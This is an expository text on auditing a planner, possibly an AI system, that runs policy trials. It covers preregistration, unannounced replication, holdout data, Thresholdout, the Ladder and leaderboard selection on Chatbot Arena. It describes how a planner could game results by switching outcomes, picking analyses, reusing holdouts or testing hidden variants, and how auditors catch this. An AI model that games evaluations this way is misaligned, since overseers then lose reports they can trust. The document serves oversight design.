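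To guard against late edits, the registry should lock its timestamps. The planner may add a dated amendment but can't overwrite the original plan, and the auditor keeps a copy. The planner should also have to name one registry as authoritative. Goldacre and colleagues found a trial with three different sets of outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol. A timestamp proves when the planner filed its plan, but not when the planner first saw the data. To check that, the auditor needs an independent record, such as the date a survey firm delivered the ratings.

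Pilots create a related problem. A planner might try eight outcomes in a small pilot and register the most promising one for the main trial. This is legitimate if the main trial uses new people, because the luck that made one outcome look best in the pilot doesn't carry over to them. It becomes gaming if the planner adds the pilot's participants to the main trial, or runs full-sized trials and later calls the failures pilots.

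The best remedy is to require registration before any trial, including pilots. For example, an independent office could assign residents to groups only after the planner had locked an entry. The FDA's list works similarly, since a company that wants to use a trial must register it first. But the planner could still experiment without the office, for instance by sending different letters to different neighbourhoods and comparing the response.

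### Telling honest changes from gaming

Planners also change outcomes for honest reasons. A questionnaire may go out of use, or a survey may fail to reach enough people at three months. Many changes only add detail. In *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials*, 51 of 54 trials had at least one substantive change, but the most common kind of change was a clearer or more specific definition of an outcome.

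This limits what a discrepancy can prove. Suppose the honest trials in the running example had undeclared discrepancies at half the usual medical rate, or about 17%. The auditor would then flag 30 of the 180 honest trials. Even if all 20 gamed trials had switched outcomes, most of the flagged trials would be honest.

Asking the planner to declare each change and report the original outcome alongside the new one would remove most of these false alarms. A planner can still declare a change and give a false reason for it, so the auditor should check which direction the changes favor across the portfolio. Suppose the planner switched the main outcome in 20 trials and the auditor can calculate the original results from the raw data. If the switches had nothing to do with the results, the new outcome should look better than the old one in about half the trials. The chance that it would look better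 in 16 or more is about 0.6%.

Comparing each new outcome with the one it replaced avoids the baseline problem in the cohort studies. But the comparison isn't conclusive, because a planner that honestly switched to more sensitive measures would also get stronger results wherever its policies worked.

### Registering studies that use AI

Registration relies on data taking time to collect, so that a plan filed in March cannot depend on results from November. This safeguard fails when an AI system supplies the data. For example, a city might ask a language model to judge from residents' diaries how lonely they are. The planner could try dozens of instructions in an afternoon, keep the one whose results favour its policy, and register it that evening as if it had not seen any results.

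Vaccaro shows how much such choices can matter in experiments that use AI agents as participants. She tested 2,430 combinations of language model, wording and other settings for anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. The results ranged from strong anchoring to the reverse, so a researcher could have reported almost any conclusion.

Vaccaro proposes a registration form that records the exact model version, the full text of the instructions, the settings and the rules for handling unusable answers. Researchers must also disclose their pilot work, including how many wordings and models they tried, and confirm that data collection has not begun. Some economists object that registration is of little use when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make registration more necessary, because nothing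 else discourages researchers from searching for the result they want. She is right that registration is needed, but her form relies on researchers to describe their pilot work truthfully. She accepts that they can lie, but argues that a written record makes lying riskier.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a commitment that is harder to fake. The researcher settles the procedure on current models, registers it with a rule for which future models qualify, and then runs it on the first qualifying model released afterwards. Nobody can search for favourable results on a model that does not exist yet. Between August 2025 and May 2026, a researcher who registered on a random day would have waited an average of 14.5 days for a qualifying model.

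They tested the idea on 20 models with 11 configurations (combinations of instructions and settings). In one task, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020, presumably all written by humans, were AI-generated. In the other, they judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, and the second day was correct about half the time. A configuration counted as a successful hack if it led a model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, or to choose the second day at least 53% of the time. On the next model, 17 of 23 hacks (74%) failed in the review task and 32 of 44 (73%) failed in the food task.

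Thomas and colleagues also registered their own experiment. Seven configurations had worked on the last model before registration, but only one of them worked on the first model after it. When the team simulated researchers who chose configurations strategically, for example by picking the one with the highest rate so far, the protocol still blocked at least 60% of hacks.

In the food task, each model judged only 100 pairs of days, so random guessing would reach the 53% threshold about 31% of the time. Of the 184 usable results, 44 (24%) reached it. If success on one model did not affect the chance of success on the next, about 76% of hacks would fail, which is close to what happened. The protocol therefore seems to remove nearly all the benefit of choosing a configuration in advance. But many of these hacks were probably luck, and the task is weaker evidence about instructions that push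 every model in the same direction. Only two of the 184 results reached 59%, the level that Thomas and colleagues give for significance in a one-sided test.

The protocol assumes that the planner has no access to the next model before its release, which would not be true of a planner that develops its own models. It also does not limit how many plans a planner registers. If each hack had a 27% chance of surviving, independently of the others, a planner that registered eight of them separately would have a 92% chance of at least one surviving. To detect this, the auditor would have to count the seven or so registrations that never led to a report.

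## Unannounced replication of selected trials

A planner can register every trial, report every registered outcome and still exaggerate its results. It might coach residents to give higher ratings, or choose among analyses that its plan left open. An auditor who repeats a trial on new people gets an estimate that the planner did not influence. Repeating all 200 trials would cost too much, so the auditor repeats a few and keeps the planner from knowing which.

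For the phone-call trial, the auditor would run the same experiment on new residents. They must be new because chance affects who ends up in which group. If the original 200 who got the calls happened to be more cheerful to begin with, that difference remains in the original data no matter who analyses it.

### How replication differs from other checks

Reanalysis uses the planner's own data. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) describes how teams organised by the Institute for Replication reanalysed 110 articles from journals that require authors to share their data and code. The teams reproduced 85% of the published results. When they made other reasonable choices, such as dropping outliers, 72% of the significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction, and the median effect was 99% as large as the published one. Results depended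 most on how the teams defined the outcome, and only 45% of significant estimates stayed significant when they changed that definition.

SCORE, a US research programme on the credibility of social science, had less encouraging results. Its teams could precisely reproduce only about half of the claims they evaluated, according to the Center for Open Science, and *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) reports that about a third proved robust when independent analysts reanalysed them. Some of the difference probably arises because the Institute chose journals that enforce data sharing.

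Reanalysis can expose a result picked from several analyses, but it can't correct for a lucky sample or detect well-made fake data. The auditor could instead ask the original 400 residents for their ratings again. That might reveal that staff had invented or coached the answers, but any lucky difference between the groups would remain.

In an announced replication, the original researchers know about the repeat and may help with it. The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, asked the original authors for materials and had them review each plan. Authors occasionally suggested testing a different effect from the same study, and by default the replicators agreed. Agreeing is sensible among scientists who want a fair test, but in an audit it would let the planner steer the repeat towards the result most likely to replicate.

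### What "unannounced" requires

When the planner runs a trial, it must not know whether the auditor will repeat it. The auditor can ensure this by drawing the sample at random after the planner has filed its results. The planner may know what share of trials the auditor repeats, as long as it can't predict which ones.

The planner must also be unable to recognise or influence the repeat. If the city's staff noticed a second phone-call trial, they could assign their best volunteers to it or coach the residents. The auditor therefore needs its own survey firm and volunteers. If the planner is an AI system that runs trials through the city's software, the auditor has to run the repeat outside that software.

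Asking for the materials of one trial would reveal which trial had been selected, so the planner should deposit the materials for all 200 trials along with its results. For the phone calls, these would include the callers' script, their training, the questionnaire and the rules for who could take part.

### How many trials to repeat

Suppose the auditor picks n of the 200 trials at random. The probability that the sample includes at least one of the 20 gamed trials is

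P = 1 − C(180, n) / C(200, n)

where C again counts the ways to choose n trials. With 15 trials, the probability is 0.81. To reach 0.95, the auditor needs 27.

Repeating a gamed trial may not be enough to detect the gaming, because repeats can also fail when the policy works. If the calls add 0.3 points, a repeat with 1,400 people has 80% power, so it will fail to give a significant result one time in five. In 15 such repeats of effective policies, the chance of at least one failure is 96%.

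Suppose eight of the planner's 40 adopted policies came from gamed trials and do nothing, while the other 32 each add 0.3 points. If the auditor repeated all 40 trials with 1,400 people each, about eight policies from gamed trials and six from honest ones would fail. An auditor who treated every failure as proof of gaming would be wrong in about six of those 14 cases.

The failure rate will be higher still if the auditor bases the sample size on the planner's estimate. A repeat with about 500 people would have 80% power if the calls added 0.5 points, as the planner reported, but only 39% if they added 0.3.

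### Comparing effect sizes

The number of repeats that fail depends on how large they are. Suppose the planner reports a gain of 0.5 points when the true gain is 0.1. A repeat with 10,000 people would still find a significant gain 71% of the time and so count as a success, even though the planner overstated the gain fivefold.

A better statistic is the average gain in the repeats divided by the average gain the planner reported for the same trials. Its expected value depends much less on the size of the repeats, and it measures exaggeration, which the auditor cannot bound from reported t-statistics alone. The auditor should use the two averages rather than compute a ratio for each trial, because a single trial's ratio becomes meaningless when its reported gain is close to zero.

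If the auditor chose the trials at random and the planner was honest, the ratio should be about 1. To test whether it is lower, it is easier to work with the gap, meaning the reported gain minus the repeated gain. As long as conditions are the same, the true effect cancels out and only noise remains. With 400 people in the original trial and 1,400 in the repeat, the gap has a standard deviation of

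√(0.2² + 0.107²) = 0.23 points

and an average of zero. This holds for every honest trial of that size, whatever the policy does, so the auditor doesn't need to know how the true effects vary.

The table applies this to a planner that reports the best of eight independent analyses in some of its trials. It gives the approximate chance that a one-sided test at the 5% level detects the exaggeration.

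| Share of trials gamed | Average exaggeration, all trials | 15 repeats | 60 repeats | 200 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03 points | 13% | 26% | 55% |
| 25% | 0.07 points | 35% | 77% | over 99% |
| 50% | 0.14 points | 77% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 100% | 0.28 points | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

In the first row, which is the running example, fifteen repeats would probably include a gamed trial but would detect the gaming only 13% of the time. Repeating the whole portfolio would raise that to 55%, and making those repeats unlimited in size would raise it to only about 65%, because the noise in the planner's own small trials would remain.

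An auditor who wants to know whether the planner exaggerates in general can do better by spreading the same number of people over more trials. Fifteen repeats of 1,400 people use 21,000 people, enough for 52 repeats of 400. If the planner games a quarter of its trials, this raises the chance of detection from 35% to about 56%. However, each small repeat measures the effect of its own policy less precisely, so an auditor deciding whether to keep the phone calls needs one large repeat.

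### Random and risk-based selection

Replicating a random sample of all 200 trials would mostly mean repeating trials that the planner reported as failures. Gaming does more damage in the 40 policies that the planner adopted, and gamed trials are probably more common there. If eight of the 40 are gamed, a random sample of 12 has a 0.96 probability of including at least one. A sample from the whole portfolio would need 27 trials for a similar chance.

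The drawback is the winner's curse, which makes the measured effects of successful trials shrink in the repeats even if the planner was honest. The table shows the expected ratio for policies that truly add 0.3 points and policies that have no effect.

| Trials repeated | Average reported gain | Average repeated gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest trials, whatever the result | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
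| Honest successes, 1,400 people each | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Honest successes, 400 people each | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Useless policies, best of eight, successes only | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |

If an honest planner ran small trials and an auditor repeated only the successful ones, the ratio of the repeated benefit to the original would be about 0.57. If eight of the 40 adopted policies were gamed, the ratio would fall to about 0.47. With 15 repeats, the standard error of the ratio is about 0.06, so the auditor could easily mistake one case for the other. The 0.57 also depends on the true effects, which the auditor doesn't know.

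A mixed sample avoids much of this problem. For example, the auditor could repeat a random 20 of the 40 adopted policies and a random 8 of the other 160, then count each adopted policy twice and each of the others 20 times. The weights correct for the uneven selection, so an honest planner's average gap is again zero. The estimate for the whole portfolio is noisier than one from a simple random sample of 28, but the auditor learns much more about the adopted policies, which are the ones that affect people.

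When choosing which adopted policies to replicate, the auditor might also favour those with suspicious results. In the Open Science Collaboration's project, findings with higher p-values replicated less often (a correlation of −0.33), and so did surprising ones (−0.24). The original team's experience was barely correlated with replication (−0.07), so a planner's good reputation isn't much of a reason to exempt its trials. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) estimates a finding's chance of replicating from its p-value, using a "predictive power curve", and checks the curve against three replication projects.

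One of SCORE's goals was to predict which findings will replicate, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) trained software agents on the outcomes of 402 replications, then tested markets of people and agents on 30 more. Only six of the 402 came from political science, so such forecasts may not work well for a city's policy trials. An auditor can use forecasts to choose which trials to repeat, but should also choose some at random in case the forecasts are wrong.

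### What the large replication programmes found

In 2011, the Open Science Collaboration began repeating 100 studies that three psychology journals had published in 2008, so the original researchers had no reason to expect a replication. Ninety-seven of the 100 original findings were positive. The replications had an average power of 92% to detect the original effects, so about 89 of the 97 should have succeeded if those effects were real and accurately estimated. Only 35 (36%) did. Schimmack says p-curve's power estimate implied a success rate of 91%. The average effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20.

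The 36% replication rate does not show that the other 64% of effects were false. If every true effect were half its reported size, a replication with 92% power to detect the reported effect would have only about 39% power, which is close to the observed rate. But in that case, more of the failed replications should have had low p-values, and their p-values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. It seems more likely that many of the effects were close to zero and some held up well.

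SCORE covered more fields and used larger samples. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect the original effects. Those that collected new data had a median power of 94.5% to detect an effect three-quarters the size of the original.

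With each paper counted once, 49% of papers replicated successfully, meaning the replication was significant and showed the same pattern as the original. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The six disciplines had success rates between 42.5% and 63.1%, but some had few papers and the differences could easily be due to chance.

These effects shrank to between 40% and 50% of their original size. In the earlier example, the effects in an honest planner's successful trials of 400 people would shrink to about 57%, so a ratio of repeated to original effect near one-half is weak evidence of gaming when the auditor repeats only successes. The same ratio is stronger evidence of gaming when the auditor repeats a random sample of the planner's whole portfolio, because the expected ratio for an honest planner is then 1.

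The success rate also depends on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures to the same project and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) argues that successful replication has no single definition. As with the statistical tests, the auditor should therefore choose the measure in advance.

Some measures are also unsuitable for an audit. The highest rate, 74.8%, came from pooling the original result with the replication and testing whether the combined effect was significant. Tyner and colleagues note that such measures might be useful only when one can safely assume that nobody selected the original results. An auditor can't safely assume this, so the audit should not pool the planner's estimate with the replication.

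The Institute for Replication reports that 87% of the significant estimates held up when its teams used new data, such as more recent survey waves. But most of the original studies were not experiments, and the teams could use new data only where suitable data already existed. SCORE's 49% is probably a better guide to how often published findings would replicate, though journals select findings differently from how a city does.

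### The Gujarat experiment

The programmes above repeated old studies, so they can't show whether the prospect of a check makes people report more honestly. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a system that included such checks, using 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India.

By law, each plant had to hire a private firm to measure its pollution and send the readings to the regulator. The plant chose the firm and paid it, so the firm had a reason to report low readings. Plants typically paid less than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that some firms never took them. Like the planner, these firms write the reports that others use to judge them.

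Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system with four parts:

- They assigned a measuring firm to each plant at random.
- They paid the firm a fixed fee from a central fund, nearly twice the usual price.
- Engineering colleges returned to measure a random 20% of the readings again, typically ten days later. The firms knew the 20% rate, but the visits were unannounced.
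- In the second year, the firms' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges' readings.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to plants under the old system. The private firms had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, a common air pollutant, but the colleges found that 59% did. The firms reported 73% of the plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the firms' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

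The new system reduced such false readings by about 80%. Reports understated pollution by an average of 0.30 standard deviations under the old system, and the new one cut this by about 70%. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from better firms joining. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

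Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last measurements. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The average reduction is also sensitive to a few very dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, it fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had evidence that those readings were genuine.

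We can't tell from this how much the return visits achieved on their own, because the plants in the new system got all its parts together. Duflo and colleagues explain that they had too few plants to test each part separately and expected the parts to depend on each other. For instance, if plants still chose their measuring firm, firms known for leniency would still win business, so return visits alone would give firms only a weak reason to be honest.

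The evidence about individual parts of the new system is weaker. Reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped, but nobody randomised their timing. Under the old system, firms that had recently had a reading checked also reported more accurately. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative, but it suggests that a firm becomes more careful when it learns that checks are possible.

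The experiment therefore supports combining surprise checks with independent pay and assignment. A city that only repeats a few trials but still sets its evaluators' budgets by their results should not expect false reports to fall by 80%.

### Gaming or changed conditions

The Gujarat colleges returned to the same plants within days and measured the same pollutants. A repeated policy trial uses different people, usually months or years later, and the policy may really work less well for them. The phone calls might help lonely residents in winter but do little for similar residents in summer. Tyner and colleagues cite a 2009 study that used President Obama as a stimulus. A replication today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on which feature of the stimulus produced the original effect.

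Their results suggest that conditions matter. In 9.7% of the papers, the replication was significant but showed the opposite pattern to the original. If the true effect is zero and the replication is sound, a significant result in the wrong direction should occur only 2.5% of the time. Some patterns in these studies are more complex than a single direction, and some replications may have been flawed, but gaming of the original studies is a poor explanation for so many reversals.

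If changes in conditions raise some effects and lower others, they cancel out in the average and only add noise. Suppose the planner games half of its trials. If true effects vary between settings with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, the chance that 15 repeats detect the gaming falls from 77% to about 64%. The auditor would still not accuse an honest planner more often, provided the test allows for the extra variation.

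Changes that all go in the same direction are much harder to deal with. Planners often try a policy first where they expect it to work best. Suppose an honest planner's policies add 0.2 points on average but lose a third of their effect in the auditor's settings. The average gap would be about 0.07 points, the same as for a planner that games a quarter of its trials. More repeats would measure this gap more precisely but would not reveal its cause.

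The auditor can prevent some of this by recruiting from the same population soon after the original trial. When the planner files its results, it should also state the conditions in which it expects them to hold. If it says that the calls help people over 70 who live alone, the auditor can recruit them. If it instead claims that the calls help all older residents, it can't later blame a failed replication on a sample with too few people who live alone.

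The auditor can also compare trials that gave the planner different amounts of freedom. For example, the planner might have deposited its analysis code in advance for half of the repeated trials and written only a loose plan for the others. A change in conditions should shrink the replicated effects in both groups, whereas a search among analyses should exaggerate the original effects only in the second. If the ratio of replicated to original effects is 0.9 in the first group and 0.6 in the second, gaming becomes a more plausible explanation, though not a certain one, since the planner may have written stricter plans for the policies it understood best.

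The auditor will rarely be able to tell from the repeat alone whether a single trial was gamed. If the repeat falls far short of the original result, that is a good reason to request the raw data and interview the staff, but not enough to justify punishing the planner, because some honest trials will fail to replicate through bad luck or a change of season.

A successful repeat also doesn't prove that the gain is real. If the callers' script encourages residents to give high ratings, an auditor who uses the same script and questionnaire will reproduce the false gain. The auditor should follow the planner's procedure but add a new measure, such as a questionnaire that the callers have never seen.

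### Trials that nobody can repeat, and the people in them

Many trials can't be run again. A city can't repeat a trial of messages about a particular election, and once it has extended the phone calls to every older resident, it has nobody left for a comparison group. Even well-resourced projects repeat only part of what they intend to. SCORE's teams completed replications for only 164 of 1,500 eligible papers, mostly because of limits on cost, time and available researchers. In the Open Science Collaboration's project, most of the studies that nobody took on needed special participants, equipment or expertise.

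The trials that an auditor can repeat may differ from the rest. Letters and reminders are easy to repeat, while large changes to services are difficult, and the planner might be more honest about one kind than the other. The auditor should draw the random sample before considering feasibility, and report how many of the selected trials it could not repeat. It should not replace them with easier ones and then apply the result to the whole portfolio. If the city wants to adopt a policy everywhere, the auditor can ask the city to wait until the selection is over, or repeat the trial in another city and accept that conditions will differ.

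Repeating trials also takes people's time and can harm them. Fifteen repeats with 1,400 people each would involve 21,000 residents, more than a quarter of the 80,000 in the planner's original portfolio. If the calls work, half of the people in the repeat go without them for three months, and repeating a trial of a harmful policy exposes more people to it. An auditor should not repeat a trial that reported serious harm just to check the report's accuracy.

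The auditor can keep the repeat secret from the planner while still telling participants about it and getting their consent in the usual way. An ethics committee independent of the planner can review the study. If the calls turn out to help, the auditor can offer them to the comparison group afterwards. The auditor can use smaller repeats when it only needs an average across many trials, and save the large ones for policies that would affect many people if the planner were wrong.

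## Holdout audits: checking claims against data and people the planner cannot touch

Repeating a trial takes new participants. An auditor can instead set aside data or people before the planner starts work, and check the planner's claims against them later. Researchers call both of these holdouts. With withheld data, the planner analyses only part of a trial's data and the auditor tests its finding on the rest. With withheld people, a random group of residents or districts receives none of the policies the planner adopts. The auditor then compares the total difference between this group and everyone else with the sum of the gains the planner claimed.

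### Splitting the data

Suppose the survey firm in the phone-call trial sends the planner the ratings of 200 randomly chosen residents, 100 from each group, and sends the other 200 residents' ratings to the auditor. The planner may search its half in any way. It then submits one finding and the exact analysis that produced it, and the auditor runs that analysis once on the withheld half.

If the calls do nothing, the withheld half will show a significant gain 2.5% of the time, whether the planner tried one analysis or a thousand, because luck in the planner's half doesn't affect the withheld half. If the planner makes eight independent tries in each of its 20 gamed trials and none of the policies works, it will find about four significant gains. The chance that the withheld data confirm any of them is less than one in ten.

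Splitting the trial reduces its statistical power. Each half has a standard error of 0.28 points instead of 0.2, so if the calls add 0.3 points, the test on the withheld half has 18% power, compared with 32% for the whole trial. At 18% power, many honest findings will fail the test. To reach 80%, the city would need 1,400 people in the withheld half and 2,800 in all.

Across the whole portfolio, though, splitting is an inexpensive way to look for exaggeration. As with repeated trials, the auditor can average the gap, here between the two halves, over all 200 trials. If the planner reports the best of eight analyses in 20 trials, a one-sided test at the 5% level has about a 41% chance of detecting the exaggeration, compared with 13% for fifteen repeats with 21,000 new residents.

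Both halves come from the same trial, so the comparison can't reveal coached residents or ratings that staff invented before the split. The survey firm also has to deliver the withheld half directly to the auditor, or the planner could look at it first.

### How repeated use spoils a holdout

The withheld half of the data is reliable for only one test. If the planner can return with a new finding each time one fails, eight independent tries give it an 18% chance of confirming one by luck, the same as if nobody had split the data. The problem can be much worse when the planner uses each result to design its next test.

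Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records. Each record had 10,000 variables and a label of +1 or −1, all random, so no rule could predict the labels correctly more than half the time. The analyst kept the variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign and exceeded a minimum size in both sets, then combined up to 500 of them into a rule. The rule appeared to be right more than 63% of the time on both sets.

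About 500 of the 10,000 useless variables pass such a check by luck. Each would predict the holdout labels correctly only about 50.6% of the time, but together they reach 63%. The analyst only checked whether each variable held up in the holdout, but that was enough to make the holdout unreliable as a test.

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a program called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout. Each claim must take the form of an average, such as the share of residents for whom a prediction is correct. The program then works as follows:

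1. The auditor sets a tolerance, an amount of random noise and a budget of failures.
2. The planner submits a claim, and the program calculates the average in both the training data and the holdout.
3. If the two averages differ by less than the tolerance, give or take some noise, the program returns the training average. The planner learns only that its claim held up.
4. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout average with noise added and deducts one from the budget.
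5. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a method of releasing statistics that reveal very little about any one person. If the answers barely depend on any single record, the planner can't tailor its claims to the particular records in the holdout. In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%, though the accuracy it reported could still be off by up to its tolerance of 0.04. When Dwork and colleagues linked 20 of the variables to the label, the analyst still found a good rule, so the protection did not block real discoveries.

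The planner can submit an enormous number of claims that hold up, because each one reveals very little about the holdout. Failed claims use up the holdout, so their number is limited. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes this limit as a weakness and proposes an alternative for a wider range of hypotheses. For an auditor, the limit is partly an advantage, because a planner that searches its own data will fail more often and reach it sooner.

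The proven guarantee requires far too much data for a city. The formula in the proof calls for about 30 million holdout records to give 200 answers that all lie within 0.1 of the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% probability and a budget of 20 failures. The formula covers the worst case, and the simulation did well with 10,000 records, but an auditor with 200 withheld ratings per trial should answer only one question about each trial. Thresholdout makes more sense for large administrative datasets that a planner consults repeatedly.

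### The Ladder

Machine learning competitions have the same problem. Teams submit predictions to a site such as Kaggle, which scores them against hidden labels and shows each team's best score on a public leaderboard. A team can learn about the hidden labels by submitting random guesses, keeping those that score better than chance, and combining them by majority vote. With 4,000 hidden labels and 400 random submissions, the combined guess would score about 57% on those labels and 50% on any others.

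Blum and Hardt (2015) propose in *The Ladder* that a leaderboard announce a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeat the old score. Most random guesses then reveal nothing, and every success raises the score that the next one must beat. The worst-case error of an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies it by ten. The Ladder's worst-case error grows with the cube root of the logarithm of that number, so the same increase multiplies it by about 1.3.

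Blum and Hardt simulated the random-guess attack with 4,000 labels. It badly inflated scores on the ordinary leaderboard but only slightly inflated them on the Ladder. They also used the Ladder to rerun a real contest with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The rankings hardly changed, so honest teams would have lost little.

The Ladder would suit a planner that keeps revising one policy, such as the callers' script. It is less useful for 200 different policies, because it gives an accurate score only for the best one so far. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) extends the problem to submissions judged on several criteria, whose weights can change between submissions. A participant with several accounts weakens the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a bound in which the data needed grow in proportion to the number of accounts. An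 auditor should therefore treat all of a city's departments as one participant.

### Choosing the best of many AI models

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, ranks AI models by showing people two anonymous answers and asking which is better. The companies that build the models don't control the votes, so the votes work like withheld data. But companies could test many unreleased variants on the site, and the leaderboard would show only the one they released.

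In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found 27 private variants that Meta tested shortly before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on the site's leaderboard for images. To see how much scores could differ by luck, they submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a second model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

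The paper's estimate of the gain from a larger search is less reliable. One passage puts it at about 100 points for ten variants, and another at about 50 points for 20 variants. Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It added that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every company, and that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlapped.

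The overlap is real, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that picks its best score is exploiting noise. The margins were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high on average. That is about twice Arena's estimate, which assumes more precise scores, and a fifth of the 100 points. Real variants also differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing among them reflects a better model.

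Votes cast after a model is chosen can help separate luck from quality. LMArena (2025) adopted a policy under which a model tested before release has a preliminary score until it collects enough fresh votes. Arena had earlier proposed a threshold of 2,000. If the site pooled 2,000 fresh votes with 3,000 old ones, 60% of the inflation from luck would remain, so scoring the model on the fresh votes alone would be better.

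Companies can still test many variants and keep the other scores private. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score and limit the number of variants, for instance to three at a time. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, adds that the public could learn from the hidden scores how good companies are at building useful models.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, ask how many hidden variants a published lead could survive. If p is the one-sided p-value of the lead and the hidden tries are independent, the answer is the largest k for which

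1 − (1 − p)ᵏ ≤ 0.05

A lead of 2.61 standard errors is still significant after correcting for up to 11 tries, and a lead of 3.01 after correcting for up to 39. Variants of one model tend to succeed and fail together, so in Yang and Chen's scenarios 27 variants are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent tries. On another site, the Open LLM Leaderboard, they found that 391 of 394 leads over the next-ranked model were too small to be significant even with no hidden variants. An auditor who doesn't know how many analyses a planner tried can use the same formula to report the largest number at which the planner's result would still be significant.

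Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that a company can also improve its best rank without private tests, by publicly submitting copies of a model, because each copy is another chance at a lucky score. They propose that every company rank its own models. Where the votes disagree with that ranking, all the models concerned get the lowest of their scores, so a lucky copy gains nothing. An auditor could ask a planner that tests several near-identical policies to rank them before the results come in.

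New votes don't help when a company tunes a model to please the voters. According to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*, Meta acknowledged entering a version of Llama 4 optimised for LMArena, and the ordinary version did significantly worse.

Whoever keeps the holdout should also be independent of the people whose work is tested on it. LMArena (2026) reports that its revenue comes from selling evaluations to AI companies and other businesses. This arrangement resembles the one in Gujarat, where polluting plants paid the firms that measured their pollution, though it doesn't show that LMArena's rankings are biased.

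### Keeping people out of every adopted policy

Before the first policy takes effect, the auditor randomly selects a group of residents, and the city gives them none of the 40 adopted policies. A year later, a survey firm collects ratings from this holdout group and from the residents who got the policies. The auditor compares the ratings to measure the policies' combined effect once the city delivers them citywide, which can't be measured with withheld data.

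Suppose each of 40 policies targets a different part of life, such as sleep or loneliness, and residents rate each part from 0 to 10, since a single rating on that scale can't show a large total gain. The planner claims an average gain of 0.5 points per policy, or 20 points in all. When the auditor adds up the 40 ratings, the served residents score 8 points higher than the holdout group, with a standard error of 3.

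A holdout of about 225 people would give a standard error of 3 points, if the served group is much larger and any two of a resident's ratings have a correlation of about 0.3. The holdout falls short of the claim by 12 points, or four standard errors, so chance differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the shortfall. Before suspecting the planner, the auditor has to work out how much of the shortfall an honest planner would have produced.

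### Subtracting the winner's curse

Let h be a policy's true effect in standard errors, so that an honest trial gives a t-statistic of h + Z, where Z is the usual noise. If the city adopts only policies whose t-statistic is above 1.96, then it adopts this one only when Z is above 1.96 − h. The average of Z above a cutoff a is

φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a))

where φ(a) is the height of the bell curve at a, and 1 − Φ(a) is the area to its right. For a true effect of one standard error, a is 0.96 and the average is 0.252 / 0.169, or about 1.5.

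So the adopted policies overstate their effects by about 1.5 standard errors on average. In trials the size of the phone-call study, the overstatement is 0.3 points per policy, or 12 points for all 40. An honest planner whose policies each add 0.2 points would claim about 20 points in total and deliver 8, as in the example. The table shows the same calculation for other true effects.

| True effect of each policy | Average claimed gain | Claimed total | True total |
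|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 18.7 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 19.9 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 0.55 | 22.2 | 16 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 26.2 | 24 |

*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern in online experiments. The overstatement grows with the noise and the threshold, and shrinks as the true effect grows.

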